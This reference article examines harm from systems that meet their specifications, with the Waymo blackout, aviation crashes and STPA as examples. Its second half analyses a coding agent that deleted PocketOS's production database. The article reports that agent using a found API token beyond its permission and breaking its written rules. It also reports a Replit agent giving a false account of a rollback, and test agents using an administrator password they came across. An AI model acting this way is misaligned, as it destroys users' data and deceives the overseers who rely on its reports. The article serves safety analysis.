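# Harm from AI systems that are functioning exactly as built

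## What it means for an AI system to cause harm when nothing has failed

Engineers know of accidents in which every part did what its designers had asked of it and people still got hurt or lost something, though the word "accident" usually brings to mind a broken part, such as a cracked pipe, a dead sensor or a coding error. Nancy Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* traces the discipline that deals with such accidents to the American missile programmes of the 1950s, which had no pilots to blame and were more complex than earlier weapons. Software has since spread the problem to cars, aircraft and factories. AI systems share it, with the added difficulty that their builders often train them toward a measurable target instead of writing out each behaviour.

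Driverless taxis provided a clear case on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The cars were programmed to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where each vehicle halts and then takes its turn. Sometimes a car also asked remote assistance, a team of people who check the scene, to confirm that crossing was safe. The team usually answers promptly, but as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, a car that has sent a request waits, by design, until someone answers.

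Waymo says this worked for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their normal volume, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. But the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing in March 2026 that trouble with the cars began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and were once on hold for 53 minutes.

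Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. Many cars stopped more than once, so some official accounts were wrong to report 1,500 stalled cars, and Waymo attributes some of the stops to ordinary congestion. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, a person had to come and move the car, which happened at least 63 times according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). In the worst cases listed in SFCTA's summary of the hearing, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

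### How a safeguard becomes a bottleneck

It is sensible for one self-driving car to ask a remote operator before crossing a junction where the traffic lights are out, but a fleet doing the same can send more requests than the staff can answer. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 6 arrive each minute and hardly any cars wait. In a blackout, 14 arrive each minute, so the queue grows by 4 cars a minute.

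| Minutes into the surge | Requests so far | Answers so far | Cars waiting | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 140 | 100 | 40 | 4 minutes |
| 30 | 420 | 300 | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 60 | 840 | 600 | 240 | 24 minutes |

In general, if requests arrive at a rate *a* and staff answer at a lower rate *s*, then after *t* minutes (*a* − *s*)*t* cars are waiting, and the next car to join the line will wait (*a* − *s*)*t*/*s* minutes. The line stays short while *a* is below *s*. When *a* exceeds *s*, the line grows for as long as the surge lasts, even though each assistant works as fast as before and each car follows its rule. If requests drop back to 6 a minute after half an hour, the staff still need another 30 minutes to clear the 120 waiting cars.

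The real situation was probably worse than a simple queue, because waiting cars block other cars. If every 50 waiting cars cause one more request a minute, the line after an hour holds about 460 cars instead of 240. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some robotaxis in the pictures were blocking others, and that freeing them may require moving particular cars first. That is hard if the software treats each car as independent. Before Waymo gave its explanation, he also suspected that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could make delays spiral.

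Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* reported that several other experts suspected a loss of cellular service, which would have been an ordinary component failure. Waymo later said the cars' requests had arrived but then waited in a backlog. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the large share of cars that eventually drove on unaided is at least as consistent with slow responses as with a lost connection.

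Waymo could have found this danger by asking how many cars might send a request in the same ten minutes, and where they would be stopped while they waited. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the outage, says the company set up the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The fleet then grew. By February 2026, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles. That ratio may be adequate when cars run into trouble independently, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same trouble at once. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had already called for emergency planning that allowed for overwhelmed remote assistants. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told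 Axios that the outage was "not an edge case", since California loses power all the time.

Waymo's fix mainly reduces the number of requests for remote assistance. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars that meet dark traffic lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to its product director, Chinmay Jain (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). In the invented example, halving the requests from 14 to 7 a minute eliminates the queue. The fix gives up some human checking, however, and covers only dark lights. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

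### Reliability and safety

Safety engineers define a loss as an outcome that the people affected regard as unacceptable, such as death, injury or destroyed data. The ambulance's 40 minutes count as a loss. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with bad surrounding conditions, leads to a loss. A robotaxi standing in a traffic lane is a hazard, and it leads to a loss when an ambulance needs the lane. A component failure happens when a part stops doing what its specification says, meaning the stated requirements or objective that its builders had to meet. In a component interaction accident, every part meets its specification but the combination is unsafe.

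Leveson's 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which every part, including the control computer, met its requirements. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. One day a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, so the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. Catalyst happened to have just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

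The reactor and the robotaxis had much the same rule, to hold still when in doubt. Holding still is safe when nothing nearby is urgent, but it is dangerous when a reaction is heating up or an ambulance needs to get past.

Leveson uses cases like these to distinguish reliability from safety. Reliability is the probability that a part will behave as specified, over a given time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it sits in, because safety depends on how the parts act together. A system can have either property without the other. A robotaxi that often fails to leave the depot is unreliable but endangers nobody on the road, while the reactor's computer was entirely reliable and the reactor was still unsafe.

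Her older example from aviation is the landing of Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. An aircraft on the runway slows down in three ways: spoilers rise from the wings and reduce their lift, reversers turn the engines' thrust forward, and the wheels brake. Reverse thrust is dangerous in flight, so the A320's designers locked it until the aircraft was on the ground, which they had to define in terms a computer could check. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, gives the conditions. The reversers unlocked only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers needed either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. The wheel brakes had a separate condition that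 also depended on wheel speed.

The crew had received a warning of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and followed their manual by flying the approach faster than normal. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the lock prevented the pilots from braking, even though the aircraft was already rolling on one set of wheels. The spoilers and reversers then deployed at once, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds later. In heavy rain and with a tailwind, the remaining runway was too short to stop on. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end and caught fire. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

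The software was not the only factor in the crash. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway about 20 knots above the recommended speed for its weight, the wind had shifted, and there was water on the runway. RVS's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*, a collection of documents kept by a research group in Bielefeld, mentions a later analysis that found fundamental causes which the official report describes but does not list as causes. The case does show that the braking logic met its specification, and that a more reliable copy of the same logic would have delayed braking for the same nine seconds. Leveson's *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* describes a later case, in 2012, when a Tu-204 touched down so softly in Moscow that its reversers stayed locked. The pilots thought the reversers were working as usual, so they called for high engine power, and the aircraft accelerated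 toward a highway embankment.

### What a search for failures can miss

Before a system goes into use, engineers often carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways it could cause a loss. Three of the standard methods are decades old. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part can fail and work out what follows. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each flow or other quantity in the design to describe possible deviations, then asks what could cause each one and what it would do.

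Leveson argues that FMEA, fault tree analysis and HAZOP all assume accidents come from component failures. An FMEA of the robotaxi would have a row for a lost connection to remote assistance, with the effect listed as "car stops and waits", which looks acceptable for a single car. It has no natural row for a connection that works while 800 cars use it. A fault tree can contain any event the analyst thinks of, but the method directs analysts toward failures, and Leveson has seen many trees with a box that just reads "Software Fails". Her criticism fits HAZOP less well. A team that applied the guide word "more" to the flow of requests would have found the Waymo problem in a few minutes, provided it had included remote assistance in its diagram of the system. Leveson's alternative is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), in which analysts look for unsafe commands whether or not a part has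 failed.

### As built, as specified, as intended

Every program literally functions as built, even one full of bugs. The phrase is useful only when we compare what the system does, what its specification tells it to do, and what people wanted from it. If a system departs from its specification, something has failed, and testing against the specification can reveal the fault. But a system that meets its specification will pass those tests even when the specification differs from what people wanted. At Warsaw, the designers wanted brakes that work on the ground and stay locked in the air, so they specified that both shock absorbers had to be compressed before the brakes would work. In nearly all landings, a plane that is on the ground meets that condition.

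Harm without failure has three main sources. One is a missing requirement, where nobody specified a behaviour that is needed for safety. Leveson describes an F-16 whose computer raised the landing gear on a test pilot's command while the aircraft stood on the runway, because the software did not check for weight on the wheels. The Warsaw accident shows that adding such a check does not fully solve the problem, because somebody still has to consider in which landings the check will give the wrong result.

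Another source of harm is a wrong objective. The system pursues a target that differs from what people care about, often a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for the real aim. AI systems are especially prone to this because training strongly optimizes them for whatever their builders measure, and some learn to score well without achieving the purpose, which is known as reward hacking. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) discuss a possible example from Britain in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had sent someone else to take their English exam. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. Raji and colleagues think the design put catching cheats ahead of protecting honest candidates, though they cannot be sure how ETS trained the model.

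The remaining source is an unsafe combination of sound parts, as in the reactor and the blackout. An analyst can always describe such a case as a missing requirement for the whole system ("the fleet shall not send requests faster than staff can answer them"), so the categories overlap. The distinction is still useful because the analyst examines something different in each category: the text of a part's specification, the target of its training, or the behaviour of all the parts running together.

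### The objection that many AI systems do not work

In the British exam case, the software may simply have been bad at recognising voices. Experts' estimates of its error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues think that critics, scholars and lawmakers far too often discuss the dangers of a system as if it did what its vendor advertises, a habit they call the functionality assumption. Yet Michigan's MIDAS program falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud, and a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority had a reported error rate of 100%. Discussing the values built into such products wrongly assumes that they work. It also makes the remedy look harder than it is. A product that does not work has no place on the market, so there is no need to weigh its harms against its benefits as there would be for a working one, and consumer protection law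 already covers false claims about products.

"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" takes 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a public repository of over 800 AI incidents and sorts them into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. The cases show that dysfunction is common and takes many forms, but they can't show what share of AI harm it causes, because the paper includes only cases where the reported harm was due to a failure of the technology.

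The disagreement is partly about what "work" means. Raji and colleagues consider three definitions (fitness for the intended use, living up to the vendor's claims, and meeting the expectations of everyone concerned) and find each inadequate. Their own categories of failure are broad enough to include the 2014 Nest smoke alarm, which people could silence by waving a hand, and so could silence by accident. In Leveson's terms, the alarm's sensor functioned correctly but a requirement was missing. The Waymo blackout would fit their category of unanticipated interactions about as well as it fits Leveson's account.

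"The Fallacy of AI Functionality" argues that the fear of misspecified objectives presumes an industry that can get AI systems to carry out any clearly stated objective, when the industry often cannot get them to work at all. This is less true of AI capability now than it was in 2022. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights on the day of the blackout, by the company's count, and much of the trouble came from a precaution added to a system that could mostly do the job. But the paper is still right to demand evidence that a system works. Claiming that nothing failed requires a specification and some sign that the system met it. Idaho's formula for setting disability assistance does not meet that standard. Its builders had to throw out two thirds of their records because of data errors and other problems, so it would be too generous to the state to call the result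 a working system with a bad objective.

### Where the system ends

Even with good evidence, whether anything failed depends on what counts as the system. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw no apparent software failure in the cars themselves, and called the episode an "operational management failure". If the system is a single car, nothing failed. If it is Waymo's whole service, including its staffing and hotline, it failed to answer as quickly as it should have. If it is the city, the episode began with a substation fire, which is an ordinary component failure.

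Leveson made the same point about causes in general in a 2004 paper. An investigator can always add an earlier event to the chain, so the choice of a "root cause" depends on where the investigator stops, which is often at someone suitable to blame. That choice affects money and reputation. In its first statement after the blackout, Waymo called the failure of the utility's infrastructure "significant", and at the March hearing its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

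Whether something has failed depends on where the system's boundary is drawn and which specification applies, so anyone who says "no failure" should name both. Harm can still occur without a failure in the relevant sense, and one test for any boundary is whether repairing the part that failed would remove the hazard. Repairing PG&E's substation would not remove it, because another earthquake could knock out the traffic lights again. More reliable cars would not have helped either, because they would have sent the same requests and waited for the answers.

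## A coding agent deletes a company's database, and an STPA analysis of it

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, which use it for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the company's live database with a single command. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write code, search files, run commands and call outside services. This one came with Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. PocketOS rented its storage from Railway, a cloud provider.

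The agent deleted the database on 24 April, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published his own account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on 25 April, and it begins "Yesterday afternoon". The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a copy of a security news article, gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday, and the same article places the deletion one day after an announcement of 23 April.

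### From a test task to a two-day outage

Crane's post is the main source for what the agent did. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where developers can safely try out changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch (its login details did not match). Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, a virtual disk.

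The agent had no permission to delete volumes. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a detailed retelling of the post, it then found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. An API token is a string of characters that a program sends with a command to prove it is authorized. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for every other command too. The agent used the token to send the command volumeDelete with the ID of the volume that held the live database.

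By Crane's count, this took nine seconds. Railway's interface required no confirmation. The backups were deleted with the volume, as Railway had warned in its documentation, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental staff had no record of the people arriving to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

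On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had recovered the data within 30 minutes of hearing about the problem (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, ABC News). So the lasting damage was small. The loss was about two days in which rental businesses worked without their recent records, and a lot of manual work that the recovery made largely redundant.

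### The founder's account and the provider's account

Crane blamed the incident on Cursor, Railway and the design of Railway's backups. Railway's first detailed answer came from its developer relations engineer, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He wrote that the request was authenticated and that "our API honored it", just as it would have run a command from a customer's script. (An API is the interface through which programs give commands to a service.) The API had always run commands from programs that proved their identity, and customers had built their automated tools to rely on this.

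The two accounts agree about the agent, the token and the command, and differ mainly on the access Railway's tokens grant and on backups. In gu-log's retelling, Crane complains that the tokens cannot be limited, so each one is effectively a master key. Abdelwahab answers that Railway offers several levels of access and that this token had the broadest. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

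Each of them is partly right. Railway's documentation page *Public API* lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace, and for one environment within a project. These limit which resources a program can reach, but not what it can do to them. PocketOS probably needed the token to manage the domains of its live service. If so, even the narrowest type would apparently have let the agent delete the live volume.

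Crane concluded that Railway kept the backups inside the volume they were supposed to protect. Abdelwahab writes that the command triggered a cascading delete, which made the backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, the web page where customers manage their services. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite for every customer. It remains unclear whether the ordinary backups were deleted or only hidden, but on Saturday morning Crane could not access either those or the offsite backups.

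Both men had a commercial interest in their version. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which uses the case to try out a method for reconstructing losses that involve AI, grades the evidence as E2. The grade would be E3 if PocketOS had kept linked records of the prompts, the agent's plans, its commands, the credentials and the backups. Without such records, the evidence is weakest on why the agent did what it did. It is stronger on the token and the interface, because Railway confirms those facts against its own interest.

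### What people knew beforehand

Railway's customers had already noticed both weaknesses. Some months earlier, in the Railway forum thread *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, a user called tlonny wrote that they often wiped test volumes and feared one day wiping the live one "only to discover backups are gone too". Another user replied that there seemed to be no protection, and someone suggested keeping a copy elsewhere. In a separate thread, which mariocodesforfun had started by asking about read-only access, a customer asked for read-only tokens for more peace of mind when using AI agents.

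Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026 and also documented the model's tendencies in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In tests where the model operated a computer and the task was impossible, it went beyond its task more often than earlier models. When asked to forward an email that did not exist, it sometimes wrote the email itself. It also got around broken web pages through accidentally exposed interfaces. Unlike earlier models, it did such things even when the instructions discouraged them. NDTV quoted the system card's finding of "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage".

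Agents had deleted live databases before. In July 2025 an agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. It then wrongly told the customer that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive promised to separate test and live databases automatically. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a third case, from February 2026, in which an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a live database and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a copy a day later.

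By April 2026, anyone who looked could have learned that agents sometimes take credentials they were not given, that Railway's tokens did not restrict which operations a holder could perform, and that deleting a volume also deleted its backups. But these facts were scattered across a system card, a page of documentation and a few forum threads. A hazard analysis is supposed to bring such facts together in time to act on them.

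### How STPA starts: losses and hazards

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Somebody or something has to keep a system within limits by giving commands and watching the results, and the analyst looks for the ways in which that control could go wrong. In their handbook on the method, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the work into four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
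2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls what.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, meaning the commands that would lead to a hazard in some context.
4. Write loss scenarios that explain how those commands could come about, or why safe commands might have no effect.

The analysis of PocketOS below is this reference's own, made with the outcome known. It can show how STPA works, but not that the company would have found the danger by using it. Leveson and Thomas intend STPA for systems still in development and have a related method, CAST, for accidents that have already happened.

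The analyst first draws a boundary around the system. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the designers have some control over. Here the boundary includes PocketOS, its coding agent and the Railway services it used, but not the rental businesses. No single organisation controlled all of this, so in practice PocketOS would have had to do the analysis itself, relying on Railway's documentation to understand Railway's services.

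The two most important losses are that rental businesses cannot serve their customers and that they permanently lose records. Three hazards could lead to these losses. Analysts derive a safety constraint from a hazard by writing its opposite as a requirement.

| Hazard | Loss it can lead to | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The running service cannot reach current booking data | Businesses cannot serve customers | The running service must be able to reach current booking data |
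| PocketOS has no recent copy that it could restore after losing the volume | Businesses lose records for good | PocketOS must always have such a copy |
| Restoring the data takes longer than businesses can work without it | Businesses cannot serve customers | PocketOS must be able to restore the data before that point |

The table omits the agent and the token because both are possible causes, and Leveson and Thomas warn that an analyst who names causes this early will overlook others. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" when stating a hazard, because the hazard is meant to define what unsafe means.

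A hazard can last a long time before it leads to a loss. PocketOS had apparently lacked a recent copy of its own for about three months before the agent acted. During that time every part worked and the rental businesses opened each morning, but deleting one volume would have caused the same outage.

### The control structure

An STPA control structure is normally a diagram, with commands running down and feedback running up. The same information fits in a table.

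| Controller | What it controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane and his staff | Coding agent | Tasks, written rules, approvals | Messages, proposed changes |
| Crane and his staff | Railway account, through the dashboard | Create tokens, schedule backups, delete volumes | Lists of volumes and backups |
| Coding agent | Railway's interface | Any command that its token permits | Success or error message |
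| Railway's interface | Storage volume | Store, back up, delete | State of the volume |
| Railway's staff | Interface and offsite copies | Change the rules, restore data | Support requests, monitoring |

The table shows two routes to the delete command, one for people and one for programs. A person who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that gave the same command through the API had no such period. According to a reply on Railway's forum, apparently from its staff, the dashboard had worked this way for some time before the incident. The reply was to *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a question from a customer, sungkhum, who had just read Crane's post. An analyst who wrote down both routes would have had good reason to ask why there was no delay on the route that didn't involve a human.

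The feedback column also has a gap. When Crane's company created the token, Railway did not warn them that the token could also delete volumes. Crane wrote that if they had known, "we would never have stored it".

### Unsafe control actions

The analyst now asks whether each command could lead to a hazard in four cases: the controller does not give it; the controller gives it; it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order; or it ends too soon or goes on too long.

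| Command | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a volume | No hazard, an unused volume remains | The volume holds live data | Agent deletes the old volume before copying its data to a new one | Does not apply to a single act |
| PocketOS grants access with a token | Agent lacks access it needs and looks for another way in | Token permits deletion although the task only concerns domains | PocketOS cancels the token only after someone has misused it | Token stays valid for months between uses |
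| PocketOS copies its data to another provider | No recent copy survives the loss of the volume | A damaged copy overwrites the last good one | Newest copy is three months old when the volume disappears | Copying stops before it reaches the latest bookings |
| Railway restores the data | Businesses stay without records | An old copy overwrites newer bookings | Restoration begins two days late | Restoration stops with some records missing |

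A complete entry also names the controller, the context and the hazard. The main entry in this case reads: "The coding agent gives the delete command while the volume holds the live database, which leaves the running service without booking data." The context makes the command unsafe. The same command would have been harmless, and perhaps useful, if the volume had held only test data.

Several cells describe what happened in April, and others describe things that didn't happen but easily could have. By Sunday, for example, PocketOS had been running on its old copy and had rebuilt some bookings by hand. If Railway had overwritten that copy with Friday's data, it could have erased that work. A table like this prompts somebody to think of such a problem before the restoration starts.

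### Loss scenarios

The next step is to look for explanations. One common kind starts with an error in the controller's process model, which is what the controller takes to be true of the thing it controls. In this scenario, the agent sends the delete command because it treats the volume as part of the staging environment. This fits well with the agent's reply when Crane asked afterwards why it had deleted the volume. It said it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging.

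That reply is weak evidence of what led to the command, because it was an apology written in answer to an angry question. As Live Science points out, language models produce text from patterns in their training and in the conversation, and they can be sycophantic. But the scenario does not depend on the reply, because the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. Any person or program that was mistaken about which volume the string referred to could have issued the same command without noticing the error.

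People also had wrong process models. Crane thought the token worked only for domains, and told ABC News "I thought we were protected". Railway had built its interface for engineers and their scripts, and assumed that whoever gave a command knew why. Abdelwahab admits that this assumption holds less well for agents, because an agent acts on its interpretation of a task, which can drift.

A second scenario comes from missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator did not show the dip, so pilots kept braking longer and harder than they needed to. Better pedals would not have supplied the missing feedback. At PocketOS, the dashboard showed no backups after the deletion, although Railway had offsite copies, so Crane spent Saturday acting on a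 mistaken belief about what he had lost. Had the dashboard shown a recoverable copy and a way to ask for it, the outage might have lasted an hour.

Over-broad authority provides a third. The agent meets an obstacle and finds a credential that gets around it, but the credential permits far more than its owner intended. Kaya and colleagues saw small models do something similar in an experiment. They built an imaginary shop, set up its database in nine systems, and had six small open-weight models carry out tasks that contained hidden dangers. In one setup they limited the agents' access to what the database makers recommend, but left an administrator's password in one of the shop's tables. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused one of their requests.

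That rate is low overall, but most agents never came across the password. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, a count the researchers made only after the experiment. In the one task designed to test for this, no agent found the password, and in 127 of 288 trials the agents instead tried and failed to guess an administrator's login. An agent that runs into a limit on its access may look for a way past it, so any credential it can reach is part of its authority, whether or not anyone meant to grant it.

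Finally, a controller can give a safe command that has no effect. Crane says that PocketOS had written explicit safety rules for its agent. These rules were a command from a person to the agent, and the agent did not follow them. In STPA, this is another scenario to plan for, and the analyst does not have to decide first whether the agent was defective.

### Two requirements and Railway's 48-hour delay

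Loss scenarios become useful when the analyst turns them into requirements. The scenario of the mistaken volume suggests a requirement that deleted live data stay recoverable until a responsible person has had time to notice, no matter who deletes it or how. Meeting this requirement does not depend on the agent being right about anything.

Railway's main change after the incident comes close to meeting it. Railway now delays deletions through the interface by 48 hours, as it already did for deletions through the dashboard, and it also delays deleting the backups. PocketOS noticed the deletion within minutes, so under the new rule Crane could have undone it on Friday afternoon. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) notes that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had announced anything comparable.

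The fix still doesn't fully meet the requirement. A volume deleted at 5 pm on a Friday is permanently lost at 5 pm on Sunday, which may be too soon if its data are used only on weekdays, although Railway does email a link for restoring it. The delay also seems to cover deleting a volume but not wiping it, which empties the volume and leaves it in place. In May 2026 a customer named muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked for help after accidentally replacing a live volume. The answer described the 48-hour period for deleted volumes but offered no similar option for wiped ones. An agent with access to the database itself can also delete the records inside a volume without deleting or wiping the volume.

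For that reason, PocketOS would still need a copy elsewhere. In December 2026, Railway still warned on its *Backups* page that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. On its page about Postgres, a widely used database, Railway says its backups protect against mistakes in the data and tells customers to export separate copies in case they lose the volume.

The over-broad token scenario leads to another requirement: "A credential must permit only the operations that its task needs." Railway's ordinary tokens do not meet this requirement. In August 2026 Railway was advising customers to choose the narrowest token that would work, but the token types still differed only in which resources they gave access to. Railway also offers agents a separate connection with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, which helps when an agent uses it. In April the agent used the older route because a token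 for it was in a file.

The experiment by Kaya and colleagues suggests that being able to undo damage matters more than limiting the agents' access. Limiting access clearly reduced losses in only two of eight database systems. In four others it left the loss of original records almost unchanged, partly because an agent allowed to delete single records for good reasons can also delete them when it shouldn't. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and none of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss of the protected records. In separate tests that ran scripted mistakes without any AI, backups set up as the makers of four database systems recommend reversed every such loss.

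The researchers used small models in an artificial shop and tried to recover the data seconds after the mistake. Still, their results are consistent with real cases. Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, written instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data.

Crane arrived at much the same requirements a day after the deletion, without any formal method. In his post, he demanded confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to specific operations, backups stored outside the volume, published recovery times, and safeguards beyond the agent's instructions. Missing safeguards are easy to list after an accident. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found more than the older methods in every comparison they cite, but supporting that claim requires evidence from analysts who did not already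 know what had gone wrong.

### An FMEA of the same system

Three rows of an FMEA, which lists how each part can fail, are enough to show how the method handles this system.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Usual precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Runs a command that its rules forbid | Anything from a spoiled test to the loss of live data, depending on its access | Written rules, human approval |
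| Railway's interface | Rejects a valid command or does not answer | Changes to the service have to wait | Try again, monitor the connection |
| Storage volume | Disk fails or data become corrupt | Service stops until someone restores a backup | Daily backups |

The method misses the danger in the row for the interface. That row covers valid commands that the interface does not carry out, but on 24 April the interface carried out a valid command at once. An analyst could add "carries out a harmful command", but that is what the interface was built to do, so it does not count as a failure mode. For the same reason, there is no obvious row for a token that grants too much access, or for the missing delay on one of two routes.

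The other rows could have revealed much of what went wrong. An analyst who enters "daily backups" as the precaution against losing a volume should ask whether the backups would survive that loss, and can find the answer in one sentence of Railway's documentation. PocketOS would then have kept a copy elsewhere, which alone would have cut the outage from two days to the time it takes to restore a backup. The row for the agent could also have helped, because nobody can fill in its effect without finding out what the agent has access to. A careful search would have turned up the token.

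Analysts using FMEA also usually rank its rows, often by multiplying scores for how severe a failure is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Leveson and Thomas object that software does not fail at random, so its failures have no meaningful probability. Their objection applies less to AI agents than to ordinary programs, because an agent can act differently each time it gets the same task, and researchers can count how often it does damage. With the databases in their standard setup, Kaya and colleagues measured permanent loss in 3.0% of trials for the best model and 16.8% for the worst. But the rate also depended heavily on the database, ranging from none on Cassandra to 15% on two others, so a company could not use a rate from someone else's test in its own table.

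### Did the agent fail?

Unlike the reactor and the robotaxis of the previous section, the agent at PocketOS reportedly broke its rules, so this case may not belong with them. In its reply to Crane, the agent quoted an instruction to never run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks, and added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane says the quoted rules match both Cursor's published instructions and his company's own.

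Read literally, the quoted rule does not cover the deletion, because it concerns Git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent deleted a volume through Railway's interface. But no sensible employee would see that as a loophole, and the agent itself described the deletion in its reply as far worse than the rule's examples. If the specification is "do what your instructions plainly mean", the agent did not follow it.

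Anthropic had published tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 overstepped its task against instructions. The tests show that the failure was foreseeable, and that anyone who relied on written rules alone was relying on a safeguard with known gaps. One could argue that the model therefore acted as documented, since written instructions are an input to a language model and do not specify its behaviour. But that argument would excuse any defect that a manufacturer disclosed, including a car maker's announcement that its brakes sometimes do not work.

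The verdict changes with the boundary, and with what people expected of the system inside it.

| Boundary | What it was supposed to do | Did it fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Railway's interface | Carry out authenticated commands | No |
| Coding agent | Follow its written rules | Yes, if Crane's account is right |
| Cursor with its guardrails | Stop commands that destroy live systems | Probably, although Cursor's documentation only says that the guardrails "can" do this |
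| Railway's whole platform | Make every action undoable, which Abdelwahab calls its philosophy | Yes, on the route for programs |
| PocketOS's service | Keep rental records available | Yes |

The people involved chose boundaries that suited them. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions, which places the fault with the customer and leaves Railway with an old command to patch. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and said little about his own company's decision to leave a token in a file and keep no recent copy of its live data elsewhere. He left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post.

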